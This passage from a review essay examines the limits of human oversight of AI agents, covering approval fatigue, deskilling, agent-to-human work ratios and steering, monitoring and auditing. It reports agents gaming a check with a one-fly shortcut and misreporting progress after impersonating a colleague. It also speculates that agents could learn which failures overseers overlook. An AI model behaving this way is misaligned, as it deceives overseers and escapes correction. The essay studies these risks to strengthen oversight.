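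The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had less to lose than developers working on their own code. The fastest clickers may also have reached 50 prompts soonest, in which case part of the decline reflects who was clicking rather than fatigue. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result because it was promoting an automatic check that blocked 89% of the same commands. Still, a detection rate of 17% near the start is too low for fatigue to be the whole explanation. The rarity of dangerous commands and the testers' trust in the agent probably mattered from the beginning.

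Many users avoid permission prompts. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and that 62% of users have either used that mode or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. Approval rates don't include actions taken without a prompt.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains. A user who could see only the command's name would not have caught the problem by paying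 more attention. Because the study looked only at reports of mishandled files, it cannot show how often automatic approval causes harm.

People who carefully review the code an AI agent writes may still approve some of its actions casually. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. The difference could easily be due to chance. A developer who reads every line of the finished code may still let the agent read a file of passwords, which the code would not show.

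In the same survey, 70% of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long developers had used agents. Knowing about such problems is unlikely to make people careless, so some unmeasured difference between the groups may explain the gap. The survey relies on self-reports, and its sample does not represent developers in general.

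### Does overseeing wear down the overseer?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the damage goes beyond missed errors because "oversight degrades the overseer". They say the needs of someone overseeing AI agents include attention, knowledge of the work and a sense of what the agent is doing. Current agents make it hard to meet these needs because they produce more plans, explanations and results than a person can follow, and because the same person has to use the system and supervise it. The overseer then starts to rely on shortcuts and practises the underlying work less. This makes the next error harder to spot, so the overseer relies on the agent even more.

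The paper contains no experiment of its own, so its case depends on the studies it cites. Some of these bear directly on oversight. In one, experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Others are less directly relevant. In an essay-writing experiment, people who used an AI system showed weaker connectivity between brain regions, but they weren't checking an agent's work. The paper also cites a blog post and an anonymous Reddit comment about how dull supervising agents can be, but these don't show how common the complaint is.

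Mitchell and colleagues go furthest beyond this evidence in describing a feedback loop. Developers often train AI systems on people's reactions. If tired overseers approve confident, easily skimmed summaries, and developers count these approvals as success, training could produce agents that are better at getting approval and harder to check. An agent might learn which failures its overseers tend to overlook. Each step is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues call the loop "potential" and have not observed it in a deployed system.

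Their slogan also covers both fatigue, which passes with rest, and lost skill, which may take months of practice to regain. Most of the evidence in this section concerns attention over minutes or hours. It is much stronger evidence that an overseer's performance declines during a session than that overseeing erodes a person's skill over the years.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. One reply is that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent asks for permission to act, and that agents are changing too fast for people to keep up. It is also unclear that adapting would help. When nearly all requests are harmless, users may adapt by clicking "approve" without reading, and could then miss a harmful one.

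### When people do catch errors

Human reviewers did much better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, and all seven would have gone ahead without review. The 34 participants who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones.

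The task was easier than approving shell commands. Out-of-bounds actions were common, making up more than a third of the total. Each prompt described the action in plain language, including any data, recipient or amount of money involved, and the decisions together took less than two and a half minutes, which is too short for fatigue. Approval rates varied widely by action. Only 21% of people let the assistant post publicly that the user was travelling, but 88% let it phone the airport to confirm the flight. Some of these approvals were probably not errors, since a person may welcome help they didn't ask for.

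Asking less often did not make people more careful. In a second group, an AI model let eight of the necessary actions through and sent the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went too far. Participants blocked 53.9% of those seven. A third group wrote rules in advance for what the assistant could always do, never do or do only after asking. They saw about 11 prompts instead of 18 but blocked only about 40% of the actions that went too far, mainly because they chose "ask" for most rules and then approved the requests. Yan added people to this group after the random assignment, which makes the comparison somewhat less reliable. Fewer prompts might still help over a full working day, when people have time to get tired.

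Overseers also need knowledge that the machine lacks. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to beat both when the people were better than the AI to begin with, but adding a person tended to make the results worse when the AI was better. Few of these experiments involved vetoing an agent's actions, but the results suggest giving reviewers the decisions where they have an advantage, such as whether a purchase is what the customer wanted.

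Task design can also reduce automation bias. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tried designs that made people think before accepting AI advice, for example by having them make their own decision before seeing it. People followed wrong advice less often with these designs than when the system only explained its answers, but they liked the designs less. Seeing exactly what will change may also help. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who inspected line-by-line comparisons of old and new code were less likely to approve four types of action without close review, including destructive commands, though these developers may have been more careful to begin with.

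Occasionally doing the work themselves can restore people's attention. In a 1996 experiment by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, people who briefly took back manual control of an automated task were better at noticing its failures afterwards. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating between manual and automated work in this way, along with enforced breaks. They have not tested either measure with AI agents, but scheduled breaks don't depend on overseers noticing that they are tired.

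The remedy depends on whether the overseer has too much to do or too little. Hallsworth, in *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, points out that both can happen to the same person on the same day. He cites a Boston Consulting Group survey of 1,488 workers that linked heavy oversight of AI to 12% more mental fatigue. Overseers fatigued in this way may need fewer systems to supervise, while someone who approves nearly everything may need harder work.

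Breaks also require more staff. Mackworth's schedule of half an hour on and half an hour off needs two people for every post, although the one resting from the screen could do other work.

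## How overseers lose skill, and how fewer are trained

A rested, attentive overseer can still lack the skill to recognise an error. Some overseers once had the skill but lost it after a machine took over the work that kept them in practice. Others never acquired it, because the machine was already doing that work when they trained. Deskilling covers both cases, but only the first can show up as a decline in someone's records, because a newcomer who never had the skill has no earlier results to compare. A doctor whose skill has faded can also probably relearn it faster than a beginner can learn it.

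### The Polish colonoscopy study

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined how well doctors who regularly had this help performed without it.

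Four Polish centres introduced such a system in late 2021 as part of a trial. The equipment then switched the AI on or off by date, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. Budzyń and colleagues compared AI-free colonoscopies from about three months before the change with AI-free colonoscopies from three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years' experience. They found at least one adenoma or cancer in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%) before the change and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

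The confidence interval accounts for chance, such as an unlucky run of patients with few adenomas, but not for anything else that changed between the autumn and the winter. To separate the effect of AI from those changes, the study needed a comparison group of similar doctors who worked through the same months without ever using AI. If their detection rate had also fallen by six points, AI could hardly be the cause. The trial's random assignment doesn't help, because the trial randomized which days had AI only after the system arrived, and every examination in the earlier period came before that.

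Patients in the later period were slightly younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, and more of them were men (45% instead of 38%). Doctors find adenomas more often in men and in older people, so the age difference would lower detection and the sex difference would raise it. After adjusting for age and sex, Budzyń and colleagues still found 31% lower odds of detection in the later period, but the adjustment could not account for differences that weren't recorded.

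Workload is another possible cause. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out that the total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Hurried or tired doctors might find fewer adenomas whatever equipment they used. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the study did not report withdrawal time, the time a doctor spends looking while pulling the camera back out. If that time had stayed the same, hurry would be a much less likely explanation.

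Osmani also doubts that doctors with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may have changed their habits instead. An eye-tracking study by Troya and colleagues (2022) gives this some support, as people's eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when AI was marking the images. A doctor who had learned to wait for the marks, and kept waiting when the AI was off, would miss adenomas while still knowing how to recognise them. A reminder might correct that habit within a week, while a lost skill needs retraining.

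It is also unclear how much the missed growths mattered. Doctors found about six advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per 100 examinations in both periods. They found six cancers before the change and eight after, too few to compare.

Budzyń and colleagues fairly describe their work as hypothesis-generating in a reply to several letters, including one by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025). Their result is still prominent because there is so little other evidence. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians only in this study.

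### What happened in Norway and Japan

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. The doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 29.7% of examinations before they had AI and in 30.0% after it was removed. The detection rate did not change significantly for either experienced or inexperienced doctors.

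This result is compatible with the Polish one. When the Polish doctors' unaided detection rate fell, they were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may wear off once the AI is gone, which would fit a change of habit. Their trial also could not rule out a sizeable loss. For the six experienced doctors, the 95% interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.76 to 1.12, and the lower end would mean a fall in detection rate from 28% to about 23%, nearly as much as in Poland.

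The Japanese evidence is harder to reconcile with the Polish study. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, studied a centre that put AI in half its examination units, so doctors alternated between working with and without it for three years. Their unaided detection did not decline. Doctors who already had high detection rates improved, and the others stayed about the same. However, three more years of experience would normally make a doctor better, which could hide some loss of skill. Pedersen and colleagues raise this problem about both the Japanese study and their own.

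The detection rate can also stay steady while what doctors find changes. Henry and East, in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), noticed that the Japanese doctors found invasive cancer in 1.8% of patients without AI but only 0.7% with it. They suggest that the AI may draw attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese team answers that these percentages represent 31 cancers without AI and 16 with it, and that differences between the patients are a more likely reason. The cancers averaged two centimetres across, so a doctor would hardly need AI to see them. Their size weakens the case that the AI helped, but it does not rule out distraction, because a distracted person can miss large things too.

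Together, these studies do not prove that experienced endoscopists suffer a lasting loss of skill. A temporary change in how they search seems more plausible. A trial could test this by randomly assigning some doctors to work without AI for several months.

### Pilots who seldom fly by hand

Airline pilots have worked with extensive automation for decades, and in their reply Budzyń and colleagues cite a study of how it affects manual flying. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) had 126 airline pilots fly an approach in a simulator without the usual automatic help. Long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings than short-haul pilots, tended to fly less precisely. The comparison can't isolate the effect of practice, because the two groups also differ in other ways, such as the aircraft they fly.

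Pilots may lose mental skills before they lose manual control. Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and found that their ability to read the instruments and handle the aircraft was mostly intact, even when they said they rarely practised. The pilots had more trouble with mental tasks that automation normally handles, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed.

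That loss is more serious for an overseer, because supervising software doesn't take manual dexterity but does require knowing what the system should be doing at a given moment and noticing when it isn't. The result also fits Bainbridge's argument that people retrieve knowledge easily only if they use it often. The result suggests that a few minutes of routine manual work each month may preserve the easier part of a skill but not the harder part.

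### Learning to program with AI at hand

It is easier to study how people fail to learn a skill than how they lose one, because researchers can teach two groups the same new thing. Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 software developers for *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. None had used Trio, a library (a collection of ready-made code) for writing programs that do several things at once. Each developer had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with it. Half, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write the full solution on request. The others had the same instructions and could search the web.

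Everyone then took a quiz without AI. According to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, the AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%. The paper gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The gap was largest on debugging questions, which asked people to find and explain faults in code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because developers without AI made more mistakes and had to fix them. The median developer in that group ran into three errors, compared with one in the AI group. Checking an AI's code also requires debugging skill, so developers who learn with AI may be least prepared for that work. But Shen and Tamkin had not planned the comparison by question type, so it is weaker evidence than the overall gap.

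Developers who used the AI to understand the library did much better than those who used it to get the work done. Three groups who asked for explanations, or asked only about concepts, averaged between 65% and 86%, about as good as or better than the developers without AI. Three others who relied on it to write or repair their code averaged between 24% and 39%. Each group had only two to seven members, and the developers chose how to use the AI, so those who were more curious or more capable may have asked more questions.

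The trial also tested only one library, one chat assistant and what people remembered within about an hour. Participants had less reason to learn Trio than they would have had if their jobs depended on it. Anthropic describes them as mostly junior, but 29 of the 52 had been programming for at least seven years. The results therefore apply mainly to experienced people learning a new tool, and less to beginners who learn to program with AI from the start. The effect could be larger for beginners, because they have no general knowledge of programming to fall back on.

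AI may also help people learn. Okumura's team cites a study by Orzeszko and colleagues (2025) in which trainee endoscopists who had AI in their initial training did better in later colonoscopies. The study used past records, so it has the same weakness as the Polish study, but the idea is reasonable. A mark on the screen immediately shows trainees what they were about to miss. Learners get little of this feedback from an assistant that writes the whole program for them.

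### Working unaided after AI help

Several newer experiments tested people immediately after taking the AI away. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave people fraction problems or reading questions, with or without a chatbot that already had the answers. After 10 to 15 minutes at most, they removed the chatbot without warning and gave everyone three more problems to do alone. Participants could skip a problem without penalty.

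| Experiment | People analysed | Correct, after AI | Correct, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, repeated | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems. People with a chatbot could pass this test by copying its answers, so more weak participants stayed in the AI group. The repeat experiment based exclusions on a test taken without AI, and the gap shrank from 17 points to six. The difference in skipping was then small enough to be due to chance.

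In the repeat, 61% of the AI group said they had mostly asked for answers. They got 65% of the final problems right, while those who had asked for hints got 76%, almost the same as people who never had AI. As in the coding trial, people chose how to use the AI, so the answer-seekers may simply have been worse at fractions. That is less likely, though, because all the groups had done about equally well on the test beforehand.

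Some of the harm may come from low motivation. People who have just lost a helpful tool, and whose pay doesn't depend on the result, have little reason to work hard at a fraction problem. An overseer who could lose their job might try harder. Liu and colleagues also didn't test anyone again the next day, so they cannot say whether the effect lasts.

In another experiment, reported in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), participants worked out the cause of a problem, some of them with AI, and then answered questions about it without AI. Earlier AI use did not lower their scores, and it slightly raised the scores of people with less education. But the questions were about the same problem, so those who had used AI could reuse what it had told them. Liu's participants had to solve new problems, which is closer to what an overseer does when a system fails in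 an unfamiliar way.

The AI's design also matters. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) summarises a study of high-school mathematics by Bastani and colleagues (2025), in which students who practised with unrestricted AI did better during practice but worse afterwards without it. A version built to guide students through the work largely avoided this harm. The paper cautions that none of these experiments establishes a durable loss of skill, but they do support the narrower claim that people who let AI do the practice learn less from it. The loss from one afternoon is small, but a trainee who practises this way for five years could qualify without having learned to work alone.

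### Why a cut in training shows late

A profession can also lose skill because fewer people enter it. Employers often take on trainees partly for the routine work they do, and AI can make it cheaper to get that work done without them. An employer that stops training people saves money immediately and can still hire experts as long as others keep training them.

Suppose a profession has 1,000 experts. Each year 5% leave and 50 newly trained people replace them, so the total stays steady. Training takes five years. (Hiring and training an air traffic controller takes two to six.) Now suppose employers halve the number of trainees they take on.

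For five years nothing changes, because the people who finish training in that time had already started. After that only 25 people qualify each year. Once the smaller groups have been qualifying for t years, the number of experts is

experts = 500 + 500 × 0.95^t

| Years since the cut | Newly qualified each year | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 50, then 25 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 25 | 887 |
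| 15 | 25 | 799 |
| 25 | 25 | 679 |
| Long run | 25 | 500 |

The number settles at 500 because 5% of 500 is 25, which again matches the number who qualify.

The delay also slows any attempt to correct the mistake. Suppose employers notice the shortage in year 10, with 887 experts left, and restore the old intake at once. The extra trainees need five years of training, so the number of experts keeps falling to about 800 and doesn't get back above 900 until about year 29. Retired experts could fill part of the gap, but their skills would have been fading in the meantime.

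Real professions are less regular. If most experts are close to the same age, many will retire within a few years and their number will fall faster. If AI halves the need for experts, 500 may be enough, but employers would have to know this about 15 years ahead.

The same arithmetic applies when the intake stays at 50 but half the new people cannot work without AI. The profession still has 1,000 members, so personnel records show no shortage, but ten years after the first such intake qualifies, about 800 of them can check the AI's work properly.

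### When a lost skill no longer matters

Many skills can be lost without harm, such as engineers' ability to use a slide rule. In their letter about the Polish study, van de Sande and colleagues prefer the term "skill reallocation". If AI reliably spots growths, a doctor can spend less attention on scanning each image and more on reaching every part of the bowel or deciding what to do about a growth. They consider this shift unsafe only when hospitals fail to preserve the abilities that people need when the AI is missing, working badly or misleading them.

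A rough calculation suggests that AI still improves detection overall if it is only occasionally unavailable. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. If doctors gain 8.1 points on days with AI and lose six on days without it, they find more adenomas overall unless the AI is off more than 57% of the time. They warn that doctors in the trials' comparison groups may also have been deskilled, which would exaggerate the benefit. If those doctors had lost the full six points, the true gain would be only 2.1 points, and the limit would fall to 26%. A hospital whose system fails for a few days a year would be far below either limit.

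The calculation works because a colonoscopy can usually wait until the system is running again, and because an adenoma missed on one day is no worse than one missed on another. It would not work for a power grid, where operators may need a skill for only one hour in ten years and cannot postpone using it.

It also does not cover an AI that misleads. With such an AI, it matters which errors the overseer has to catch. A doctor who no longer searches well can still correct false alarms by looking at a marked spot and judging it harmless, but finding a growth that the AI failed to mark requires searching. Levartovsky and Kopylov, whose letter appeared next to that of van de Sande and colleagues, worry that doctors come to look for the AI's marks instead of for polyps. Doctors who did this would miss the polyps that the AI failed to mark.

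Some skills are also needed to learn others. Liu and colleagues concede that a calculator can do fractions, but a pupil who never learns fractions will struggle with algebra. An adult who has learned algebra can forget the arithmetic with less harm. Handing a task to a machine is therefore safer for people who have learned the skills that build on it than for those who are still learning them.

The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* proposes a stricter test: whether the overseer could still do the whole job without the AI. This is too strict where a person can recognise every error on sight, as with false alarms, but about right where errors leave no trace for the overseer to react to. The article recommends regular practice without AI, and so do van de Sande and colleagues, who add that hospitals should measure performance with and without AI separately.

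Working with the AI switched off some of the time may not be enough practice to keep doctors' skills up. After the Polish centres introduced AI, doctors still did 648 of the 1,382 colonoscopies (47%) without it. If those doctors did lose skill, working unaided almost half the time did not prevent it. One possible reason is that a doctor who misses an adenoma seldom finds out. Doctors who practised on recorded examinations with known answers would find out what they had missed. Similar feedback helped Mackworth's watchers, who kept up their performance when they were told whether they had caught each signal.

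Employers would also have to make sure the practice is unaided. In two of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, between a quarter and a third of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it despite explicit warnings.

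## AI agents that outnumber the people overseeing them

Even an expert who stays in practice has only about 40 working hours a week, while a company can start as many AI agents as it can pay for. Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* describes an Anthropic report that agents in the company's own workforce worked more hours than people for the first time in March 2026. Most figures on how closely people oversee agents come from the companies that build the agents. Those companies have the best data, but they also gain if customers believe agents need little help.

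### From approving actions to interrupting them

For Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), researchers compared new and experienced users of Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions behind them used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.)

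Anthropic's explanation is that people change how they supervise agents as they gain experience. New users check each action beforehand, so they rarely need to stop the agent halfway. Experienced users let it run and step in when something goes wrong, which is a shift from human-in-the-loop to human-on-the-loop oversight.

This is plausible, but an interruption is weaker evidence of careful watching than it seems. Anthropic sorted 500,000 interruptions by reason, and the most common, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In another 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users interrupted because they had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. The interruption rate also leaves out mistakes that users didn't notice. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may set harder tasks, which would need more human input anyway.

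The figures on automatic approval cover users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before Anthropic published the study in February had averaged about five a day. Users this active are unusual, and they may have trusted the agent more from the start.

The median turn lasts about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat. Among Anthropic's own staff, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Many of the earlier interventions had probably become unnecessary.

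Anthropic also sampled nearly a million individual actions by agents that other companies had built on Claude. A human appeared to be involved in 73% of them. The share was 87% for the simplest work and 67% for the most complex, though a safety manager would want more involvement in complex work. Approving every step is impractical when a task has hundreds, and complex tasks may come from experienced users who approve less. Claude classified the actions and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so the true shares are probably lower.

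Only 0.8% of the sampled actions looked irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but that is still about 8,000 actions. An overseer who steps in afterward can do little about them.

Agents also stop on their own to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code did so more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Users therefore do not have to watch constantly, provided the agent recognises when it is unsure. Anthropic cautions that Claude may ask needless questions or ask at the wrong moments.

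### What it means for an agent to "lead"

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its own AI research and development Claude does. The index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (AI working alone). At level 3, the AI does large parts of the work under close direction. At level 4, called "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that the share Claude leads rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Over 90% of the work had reached level 3 or above.

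None had reached level 5. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, an AI at that level would find a problem, decide what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and put it into use without a person. A person therefore still supervises all of the 26%. But someone who used to direct each stage now receives something close to a finished result, which saves time only if judging the result is quicker than directing the work was.

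Anthropic based the index on Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports the company's admission that there is no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to assess AI's work is risky. The rise is so large that moderate errors would not reverse it. The exact level is less certain, because distinguishing "large parts under close direction" from "most of a task" requires judgement.

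METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, has also examined Anthropic from the inside, according to the website Globaia. In this second-hand account, AI had sped up the company's progress mainly by helping researchers, and could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training a model. This is consistent with an index that has nothing at level 5.

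In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Anthropic analysed more than a billion of their decisions from that month. If a person spent ten seconds checking each one, a billion decisions would take about 2.8 million hours, or a month's full-time work for more than 17,000 people. Automated monitors do the checking instead, and about 50 high-priority cases a week reach a human, which would fill little more than one full-time job if each took an hour.

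The small number of cases could mean that serious trouble is rare, or that the company passes on only as many cases as its reviewers can handle. The company could find out which by having people read some of the cases that the monitors ranked just below the top 50. If those were nearly as worrying, it would need more reviewers.

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which does well-defined research tasks under human direction. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports OpenAI's figure that over half of its agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours needed human intervention. The figure excludes failed tasks, some of which might have succeeded if someone had stepped in. It also does not distinguish between a one-word answer and an afternoon spent rescuing the task.

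| Company figure | What it counts | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Claude "leads" 26% | Work in AI research and development | Set the task and supervise |
| Anthropic: automatic approval in over 40% of sessions | Coding sessions by very experienced users | Interrupt when they see a problem |
| Anthropic: a human involved in 73% | Single actions by other companies' agents | Anything from giving instructions to approving the action |
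| OpenAI: over half needed intervention | Successful tasks of four to eight hours | Step in at least once |

The two companies define their measurements differently, so nobody can use them to rank the companies. One long task with a single intervention may contain hundreds of actions that nobody approved, so an agent could need a person in most of its tasks and still take nearly all of its actions without one.

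### Where the human hours go

By August 2026, the agents that Anthropic's employees directed themselves were working about six hours for every hour of the employees' time. In research the ratio was 19 to one. According to Diario TI's *Anthropic registra una menor proporción de contrataciones técnicas iniciales*, Anthropic assumed that each person works 40 hours a week and added up the running time of agents and their helper agents, leaving out waits of more than 30 minutes. The ratio measures time rather than work done, so an agent that takes an hour over a ten-minute job counts for the full hour.

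The ratio of agent work to employees is still a useful guide to how much attention the work can get. An employee who did nothing but supervise would have ten minutes to check each hour of agent work, or about three minutes in research. Financial Express reports Anthropic's estimate that reading all the output of their interactive sessions would take engineering and research employees 424 hours a week, about two and a half times the hours in a week. The estimate is 43 hours for finance and accounting and 35 for sales.

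With this much output, people must be selective about what they read. An engineer who spent ten hours a week reading would see a little over 2% of it and would depend on summaries or luck for the rest. These figures don't prove that important things go unread, since nobody needs to read every line an agent produces.

Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that the agents spend around 80% of session time waiting for people. Some of that waiting probably happens because users are away, but much of it suggests that human attention limits how much the agents can do.

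Waiting also protects against mistakes, because an agent that has paused for an instruction, like a stopped machine in the repair model, is not making new ones. A company can shorten the wait by giving each employee fewer agents to direct or by letting the agents continue without asking. The second option costs less but removes the protection that waiting provides.

Anthropic's staff have also taken on new work, which the company calls "meta-work", building systems to manage agents, track their performance and coordinate what they do. The share of interactive Claude sessions devoted to this rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026, though this doesn't measure how much of their week employees spend on it. Some of this work may save time later, if a tool built once makes hundreds of agents easier to follow. Coordination between people has not shrunk either, as the median employee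 spent 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier.

### Steering, monitoring and auditing

Someone who can read only a fraction of an agent's work has to choose when to look. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a 2026 study by Passi and Singh for the research institute Data & Society, describes three oversight practices. People steer an agent before it starts by setting its limits and explaining the task, monitor it while it runs, and audit its results and records afterwards. The study draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, where scientists were testing how well agents did ordinary research tasks.

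In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It was supposed to calculate an average for each fly and then average those across the group, but it used the data from a single fly instead. By chance, that fly's speed was close to the group's, so the answer fell within the accepted range and the agent would have passed. The scientists found the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's work. On another set of flies, the same shortcut could have given a badly wrong answer.

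Auditing how agents reached an answer can take much longer than checking the answer. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents had to find the westernmost and easternmost US cities where presidents were born. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log ran to 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read.

Monitoring works better if the overseer knows what to look for. In the laboratory, an agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. The lead researcher plotted the positions of the left and right front legs, which should move in alternation when a fly walks. If they didn't, something had gone wrong before the labelling began. The plot took seconds to check, but it could not reveal every fault. Some programming languages number a list from zero and others from one, and an agent that confused the two conventions could shift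 every label by one video frame while the plot still looked right.

Steering an agent shifts work to the start of a task. The scientists disagreed about how much of the method to put in their instructions. If they included too little, the agent might fill the gaps with bad assumptions, but if they included too much, they would be doing the hard part themselves and the agent's success would be weak evidence of its ability. In one small trial, the agent did slightly worse with sparse instructions but was more expensive to run with detailed ones.

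For a small team, the main difference between steering, live monitoring and auditing is how the workload grows. In steering, one good set of instructions and limits can serve a thousand similar runs. The work of live monitoring grows with the number of agents running at once, and it must be done while they run. Auditing can be done when someone is free, and on a random sample, but that is too late to stop an email that has already been sent. It therefore makes sense to use scarce expert time first on steering, then on monitoring the few actions that nobody can undo, and to audit a sample of the rest.

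Passi and Singh argue that agent builders have focused mostly on giving users ways to intervene, such as pause buttons and approval prompts. These are of little use to someone who cannot tell what the agent has done or when to stop it. Passi and Singh's evidence is stronger for auditing than for live monitoring, because the scientists they observed ran agents on prepared tasks and examined the records afterwards. The evidence also comes only from experts who knew exactly what a correct method looked like.

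Checking a run only at the end can mean finding an error long after it was made. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 95 failed runs by multi-agent systems. The median error occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the error and its visible result was two-thirds of the run. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the failure, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on the contradiction.

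In another reported case, an agent was supposed to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some code was. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. A person who checked the run after the first few of those turns could have kept the rest from being wasted.

Checking a run early may therefore be more useful than reading its final answer carefully. The study doesn't show how much more useful, because it included only failed runs. Successful runs may contain just as many apparent contradictions that turn out not to matter, and an overseer would have to spend time checking each one. The study also used an AI model to annotate the runs, although in most cases the model's judgement was compatible with earlier human labels.

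### Whether review can keep pace

He and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers whose pull requests rose to 2.09 times the baseline. The share of pull requests that reviewers merged stayed about flat, as did the share that developers later reverted (undid). If reviewers had simply been unable to keep up, unmerged work should have piled up and the merge rate fallen.

Even with a flat merge rate, the increase in pull requests means much more work for reviewers. A team that used to submit 100 pull requests a month and merge 80 would now submit 209 and merge 167. If its reviewers had 50 hours a month, they could previously spend 30 minutes on each pull request. Without more time, they would now have about 14 minutes. That could be enough if the changes have become smaller or easier to read, but the reviewers may also have read less carefully.

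The merge rate cannot distinguish between these explanations. Suppose that 10% of the original pull requests had a serious fault, and that reviewers caught 90% of those and rejected another 11% of all submissions for other reasons. They would merge 80% of submissions, including one faulty change a month. If reviewers then caught only half the faults while the share of faulty submissions rose to 18%, they would still merge 80%, but about 19 faulty changes a month would get through.

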